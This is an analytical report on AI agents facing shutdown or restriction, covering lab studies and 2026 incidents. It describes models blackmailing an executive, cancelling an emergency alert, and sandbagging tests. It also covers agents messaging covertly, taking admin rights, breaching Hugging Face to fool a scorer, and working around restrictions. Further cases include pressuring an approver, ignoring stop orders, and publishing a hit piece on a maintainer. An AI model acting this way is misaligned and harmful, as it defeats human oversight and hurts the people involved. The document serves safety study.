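Anthropic's June 2025 study of *agentic misalignment* comes closest to testing retaliation because, unlike these other tests, it gave models a way to harm the people switching them off. It placed sixteen models from several companies in fictional businesses as agents with access to company email. In the best-known scenario, described by VentureBeat, the agent learned from the emails that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. and that the executive involved was having an affair. Claude wrote to him that it would reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

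Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In these runs, the models faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's new direction. The researchers then tested each pressure alone. All sixteen models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when they faced only the goal conflict. Models still blackmailed the executive when they faced only the threat of replacement, even though the new model would have the same goal.

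That last result is hard to explain with the instrumental argument, since a better model with the same goal would continue the work. Some agents wrote that they distrusted the new model's real intentions, which would again give them an instrumental reason. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical. These stated reasons may not be what caused their behavior.

Instructions not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. The researchers left out other safeguards, such as having a person or program check the agent's messages before they went out.

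In a more extreme scenario, the executive was in mortal danger in a server room and the agent could cancel the emergency alert. Most models canceled it and let him die, in up to 94 percent of runs. This is closer to pre-emption than to a threat, because the agent demands nothing and removes the person who was going to replace it.

### Coercion or role-play

The researchers worked hard to produce the blackmail. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Aengus Lynch, who led the study, as saying that he went through hundreds of prompts. He made the chief executive unreachable, had employees' objections fail and set an imminent deadline, all to steer models toward seeing harm as their only option. Anthropic said that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (Fortune, 2025). But prompts that Lynch had developed on a Claude model worked unchanged on models from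 other companies, so the behavior was not peculiar to one model.

The blogger nostalgebraist dismissed the scenarios as obviously fake, then wrote versions closer to ordinary use that gave the agent less reason to worry about its replacement. Claude Opus 4 still often acted strategically to preserve itself, which he found more alarming than Anthropic's results. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that a model should not commit blackmail even in an unrealistic setting.

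Anthropic later found evidence that role-play was part of the cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Claude 4 models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of agents using tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

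The models may have blackmailed the executive because they were role-playing, but the blackmail was still coercion. The message contained a demand, a threatened harm and a way to avoid it. A real executive who received it would face the same choice whether or not the model was role-playing. The cause does matter for predicting how often models would do this. If they were completing a familiar kind of story, they should blackmail people much less often when the shutdown is routine and the inbox contains no secrets.

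In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to judge whether the setting was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where it wrote that the setting was real and 6.5 percent of runs where it wrote that the setting was a test. If the blackmail were simply role-play, it should be more common when the model recognizes the setting as fiction and can play along. However, a model could also call the setting real as part of the role. Both rates are well below the 96 percent in the main runs, so asking the question may have changed the behavior.

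### Results for newer models

The blackmail rates from 2025 do not apply to newer Claude models. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test.

A model that scores zero on this test may still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. They also trained a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas. This improved its test results as much as training on test-like scenarios did, used about a twenty-eighth of the data, and carried over better to other situations.

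Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures in models from six developers. They found agents secretly sabotaging research the agents objected to, helping users commit fraud and mislabeling data. They searched for scenarios that would produce such behavior, so their results show that it can happen, but not how common it is.

The broadest recent evidence on shutdown itself comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested fifteen models in November 2026. In each of their 142 scenarios, a simulated human leaves the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The researchers counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, including protests before it complied. They found self-preservation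 in 26 percent of 6,944 runs, and in 70 percent of those cases the step the human needed never happened.

The rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 percent. Haiku handed the decision back to the human in 43 percent of its cases. The researchers classed this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though many operators would prefer an agent that asks. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often acted covertly or intervened directly, and it blocked the outcome in nearly nine in ten of its cases.

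The agent's statements often did not match its actions. In 35 percent of self-preservation cases, it promised to take a step and never did, and in another 9 percent it falsely claimed to have taken one. Some of these mismatches may be failures of ability, such as ending the conversation too early.

The agents showed self-preservation most often when they stood to lose access or computing power, in 69 percent of runs. Shutdown ranked near the middle. Restricting the agent instead of deleting it permanently cut the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome from 24 to 12 percent. This fits the idea that a system is easier to stop if it keeps something by complying, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior hardly changed.

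To see whom the behavior protected, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different consequences.

| Behavior | Rate in one version | Rate in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling data for a deception detector | 21% if it would monitor the agent | 7% if it would monitor another agent or a person |
| Failing a knowledge test on purpose | 24% if a high score meant replacement and deletion | 5% if the score had no such consequence |
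| Self-preservation when asked to uninstall itself | 54% if its memory held a free clinic's only notes | 10% if it did not |
| Opposing a cost cut | 51% if it would remove the agent | 64% if it would remove an ordinary tool |

In the first two pairs, agents acted partly to protect themselves. In the other two, they also resisted for the sake of patients or to keep a tool that was not an AI. A high rate of "self-preservation" can therefore reflect considerable concern about losing something useful.

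It is hard to say how far resistance to shutdown has fallen, because the tests differ so much. Grok 4 interfered in up to 97 percent of Palisade's runs, while Grok 4.6 failed to comply with at most 0.4 percent of verified requests in *ShutdownMod*. But Grok 4 could interfere with the shutdown, whereas Grok 4.6 could only ignore a request. The newest top-of-the-range models now comply in most settings, though others released in the same year do not.

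A low rate may also rise with further training. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automatically produced thousands of small training sets that look ordinary but cause unwanted behavior, in some cases opposition to shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the sets predicted the side effect correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The behavior tests scored models' written answers, so a model that argued against its shutdown might not act to prevent it. Even so, a company that retrains an agent on harmless business data would be wise to repeat its shutdown tests.

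### When a model recognizes the test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can have a low measured blackmail rate without being safe. A model with Claude Opus 4's figures would commit blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs it takes for real and 6.5 percent of those it takes for tests. If it recognized half the runs as tests, its measured rate would be about 31 percent. If a later version recognized 99 percent of them and was otherwise unchanged, the measured rate would fall to about 7 percent, even though the model would still commit blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs it took for real.

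Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety document published with the model, reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

Models that suspect a test do not always behave better. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes took the shutdown message for part of the puzzle it had to solve. Without an advance instruction, this idea appeared in the model's reasoning in 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply. Failures were much rarer with an advance instruction, but the idea appeared in 89 percent of them. Recognizing the artificial setting may have caused resistance in that experiment. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model most prone to covert sabotage in one of their scenarios, was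 also the most likely to mention a test. It sabotaged the work only slightly more often in the runs where it mentioned one.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether awareness of being evaluated affected their results. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced the rate of self-preservation only from 68 to 60 percent. Two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read identified almost every run as a test but still showed self-preservation. The researchers think this awareness is unlikely to be the main cause of their results. Their evidence is weaker on whether a model with a low rate of self-preservation would behave worse if it believed the danger was real.

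Shutdown tests may be harder to recognize as tests when they are set in real work. *ShutdownMod* used two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Real developers' sessions with a shutdown request added scored 0.79 on average, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts from ordinary use. Sessions built from standard benchmarks scored 0.95 or more. Compliance was high in the developers' sessions too, and four of the seven models always complied. This is some of the best evidence that models don't behave well only when they recognize a test, but the models that judged the transcripts were not the ones being tested.

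In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from very low to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Which conditions the tests supplied

Most of these findings concern resistance to shutdown or something milder. The models Palisade tested resisted by interfering with a shutdown mechanism. An agent that keeps working after a stop request, without interfering with the mechanism, is a milder case.

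There is less evidence of evasion. In tests in late 2024, OpenAI's o1 found messages saying that it would soon be replaced. It tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 percent of runs, according to Chin. Models have also acted to protect each other, which Fortune (2026) calls "peer preservation" in its description of University of California research. The forms listed in Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* include copying another model's weights, inflating that model's test scores and tampering with its shutdown. Protecting another model has no obvious benefit for a model's own task, so the instrumental argument explains this behavior poorly. The researchers suggest that models may have learned it from human examples of protecting others.

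Only Anthropic's 2025 scenarios tested retaliation, and they included nearly all the conditions it requires. The numbers in the table refer to these five conditions: (1) the shutdown is slow or incomplete, (2) the system learns of it in time to act, (3) the system prefers to keep running, (4) it has the means to do harm, and (5) doing harm serves it better than the alternatives.

| Test | Behavior it could reveal | Conditions supplied | Condition under test |
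|---|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues; Google DeepMind | Resistance | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| *ShutdownMod* | Ignoring or refusing a stop request | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Delay, deception, resistance and evasion | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic's blackmail scenario | Retaliation | 1, 2, 4 and most of 5 | 3, and willingness to do harm |

In the blackmail scenario, the agent learned of the shutdown beforehand and had both a secret to use as leverage and a way to send the threat. The researchers had also closed off the peaceful alternatives, which largely met the fifth condition. The 96 percent figure is the rate at which two models chose blackmail under these conditions. Estimating the probability of retaliation from it would also require knowing how often a real shutdown gives an agent the same warning, the same leverage and no better option, which these experiments were not designed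 to measure.

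## What happened when real AI agents were blocked or cut off

Anthropic's researchers built the secret, the deadline and the lack of alternatives into their blackmail scenario, but real incidents aren't staged this way. People blocked or cut off AI agents several times in 2026, and some of these incidents left detailed records. In the largest, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

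### A month of attempts to stop OpenAI's agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a program. Each agent had its own isolated environment, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others, but they could all reach the same internal store of software packages. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes several points at which staff could have stopped the agents, or tried to.

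On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages in the package store. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, but staff found evidence of this only on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store.

This time staff took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a new store without the flaw the agents had used. The team on 27 June had seen the agents' messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. They treated the incident as a security flaw to repair, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

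Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new store came online, agents used it to reach the public internet. By that afternoon they had also found a new way to leave messages. The old messages were gone, but OpenAI had trained the model behind many of these agents while earlier agents were using the first message board. It later found that this training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication, a habit that clearing the store could not remove from the model's weights.

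The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and kept extending their access until the company shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents, though the company did not know whose they were. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face because it was worried about its own data. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

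On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. Revoking a credential does little if an agent has the key that makes new ones, as these agents did.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. Overnight they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages. On 20 July they blocked ExploitGym from running and traced the Hugging Face attack to their own agents. By 23 July they reported that every workload using that family of research models had stopped. Two days later OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found one more saved version of the model in light use and shut it down.

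The shutdown therefore took about ten days, even though OpenAI owned the machines and everyone in charge of them wanted the agents stopped. Staff could end a run once they found it, but finding everything was slow, and OpenAI had not yet built its central halt system.

### What the agents were after

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

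Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, have never been solved by any model, but those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the work. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject such an answer, so they set out to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

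The agents carried out the whole attack to get around a kind of scorer that OpenAI was not using. They could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents or the group. None of the categories concerned avoiding shutdown. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully, but it fits the rest of their evidence.

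### Agents that gave up their own runs

Each agent had a limited budget, and its run ended when it submitted an answer or the budget ran out. Some of the group's experiments could destroy the run of the agent that tried them, but agents volunteered anyway. One tried to crash its own environment to see whether it would restart in a useful state. Its messages stopped, and over the next ten minutes the others concluded that the loss was permanent and told one another not to repeat the test.

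Another agent had promised to try a risky experiment and then asked for a delay. A third agent pressed it to keep its word because the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness favored going ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went ahead. The agent that first proposed a way to send back information about the scorer encouraged others to take the risk, but removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer.

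These cases fit the instrumental argument better than the idea that each instance protects itself. When the agent that founded the board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Stopping the founder after this handover would have achieved little. Agents also kept backup notes on the board so that a restart would not wipe out what they had learned.

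The volunteers often gave up less than it seems. Many had already seen the answer to their task and expected the scorer to fail them for it, so they thought they had little left to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together, so some of the sacrifices may have come from habit rather than a calculation about the group's interests.

When someone tries to stop such a group, the danger of provoking any one instance may be smaller than it seems, but the group may have more reason to protect its shared project. Agents that accept the end of their own run could also make more believable threats, because they might carry one out even if doing so harmed them. The investigators describe agents pressuring each other this way, but not threatening people.

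### How the agents reacted to losing access

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and activity there fell sharply. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the investigators' AI tools had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. The agents do not seem to have expected to stop, so they had no chance to respond.

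When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, some did not recognize the lockout as a defense. One took the error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another reported to the board that its stolen credential no longer worked. Agents also regained administrator rights over OpenAI's package store that day, but neither report presents this as a reaction to the lockout.

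Neither report describes any act against the people who cut the agents off, though the agents had some means of harming them. They had gained access to Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and one held a credential that could delete or restart the company's working machines. That agent wrote that using the credential would be a serious ethical risk and held back, but it kept using other stolen access. When another agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for data, a third vetoed the email as manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's report does not mention any attempt to use those credentials to switch off the monitoring.

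This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July, six days before OpenAI began its shutdown. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches of the transcripts, covering deceiving people, evading security checks and warning humans about the attack, but they did not search for threats or harm to the staff responding to it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to run the searches, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's report covers the later days but does not describe the agents' reasoning as staff shut them down, which would be the most direct evidence on retaliation.

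### Working around a restriction

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

On 9 October Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude agents taking unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the agent had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

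A restriction differs from a shutdown order because it blocks one way to reach a goal and leaves the agent free to try others. The cases are still a warning for anyone who plans to stop an agent by blocking its tools one at a time.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control that avoids this problem. When a monitoring program detects an attempt to probe or escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the task is already over, the agent can't try again or react to the person's decision.

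In another set of tests, Liu and Gold report for CNN, Britain's AI Security Institute studied Anthropic and OpenAI models with some of their safeguards lowered. While carrying out a task nobody had authorized, the models pressured a human approver through *social engineering*, which means manipulating people to get past security. Anthropic's most advanced model also used fake identities to deceive real people. Pressuring an approver, whose job was to hold the models back, comes closer to resistance than anything in the Hugging Face reports. But that person was deciding whether to allow an action, not whether to switch the models off.

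### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, an AI agent ignored a direct order to stop. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act through its owner's computer and accounts. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox.

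AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the Meta AI director repeatedly ordered the agent to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, and wrote that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the deletions ended only when she killed every process on the machine. A later message from the agent acknowledged that it had violated her instruction, and included an apology and a promise not to do it again.

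Yue says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that the larger inbox triggered *context compaction*. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the software replaces older text with a shorter summary. Compaction removed her instruction to wait for approval. The agent's promise could disappear the same way unless someone stored it where compaction would not remove it.

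Compaction explains why the agent began deleting, but not why it carried on after she told it to stop. The software may not have passed her new messages to the model until the actions already under way had finished. Khan's tests found similar faults in other agent software with no model involved. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent tried to protect itself, and it did not interfere when she went to another room and stopped it by ending its processes.

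### The agent that attacked a programmer

The case closest to retaliation came earlier the same month and involved Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. According to Willison (2026), an account run by an AI agent submitted a small code change to make the software faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

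The post accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and said he had turned down the code because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had searched his earlier contributions for material to make him look like a hypocrite. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on the code-sharing site GitHub afterwards, and that nobody had claimed responsibility for it. Shambaugh did not know whom to ask to switch it off.

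The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator switched between several AI models. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* says the agent ran scheduled tasks with minimal supervision. The operator apologized to Shambaugh and, according to The Decoder, denied ordering the post or reading it before it was published.

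Even on this account, the operator played a part in what the agent did. The operator gave it the accounts, let it publish without review and left it running. Its standing instructions included "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator could not say which model had added or changed some of these lines, but suspected that the changes began after connecting the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Instructions like these could lead an agent to attack someone who refused it, even if it had no wish for revenge.

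The claim that nobody ordered the post depends on the account of the anonymous operator, who has an obvious reason to blame the software. People have posed as AI agents before, and 404 Media found a lot of this on Moltbook. The operator's story is plausible, since models in laboratory tests have done worse with less encouragement, but nobody has confirmed it.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He sees it as a sign that agents already in use might carry out blackmail threats. If he is right about the post's purpose, the agent harmed him because he was blocking its task and the harm might help it finish, which would be coercion. It would not be retaliation against a shutdown, because he had rejected one piece of code and had not tried to stop the agent.

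### The cases by outcome

The table includes the OpenAI research model that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, whose run a person had to end by hand.

| Case | What people did | What the agents did | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store, 5 July | Took it offline and revoked credentials | Later agents found new routes through its replacement | Evasion, by successors |
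| Hugging Face's lockout, 13 July | Cut off stolen access | Some waited or reported the loss | Compliance |
| OpenAI's shutdown, 19 to 29 July | Ended the runs and locked away the weights | No recorded reaction | Compliance, as far as anyone has reported |
| OpenAI's research model, 20 September | Ended the run by hand | No recorded interference | Compliance |
| Anthropic's October review | Restricted what agents could do | Mostly worked around the restrictions | Evasion |
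| AI Security Institute tests | Required a person's approval | Put pressure on the approver | Resistance |
| Yue's inbox | Ordered a stop, then ended the processes | Kept deleting until the processes ended | Ignored order, cause unclear |
| Shambaugh's rejection | Refused a piece of code | Published an attack on him | Nearest to retaliation, but with no attempt to stop the agent |

In five of these cases, people cut off agents that were already at work: the three in July, the one in September and Yue's. None is known to have led to retaliation, but five is a small sample. If 45 percent of such stops provoked retaliation, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in five. Counting the agents separately would not add much evidence, because most of those in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same model and shared their plans.

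The five cases are not a random sample either. Routine shutdowns that work generally go unreported, so trouble looks more common than it is. Evasion may be undercounted, because an agent that escaped unnoticed would not be in the table. Many of the agents were also being tested with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that its research agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for its public products.

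The cases also provide little evidence about how an agent would act if it knew a shutdown was coming and had leverage over the person who ordered it. The agents that Hugging Face locked out had powerful means of doing harm, but some did not realize that anyone had acted against them. Yue sent her agent orders to stop, though it may not have received them, and there is no sign that it had anything to threaten her with except the emails it was already deleting.
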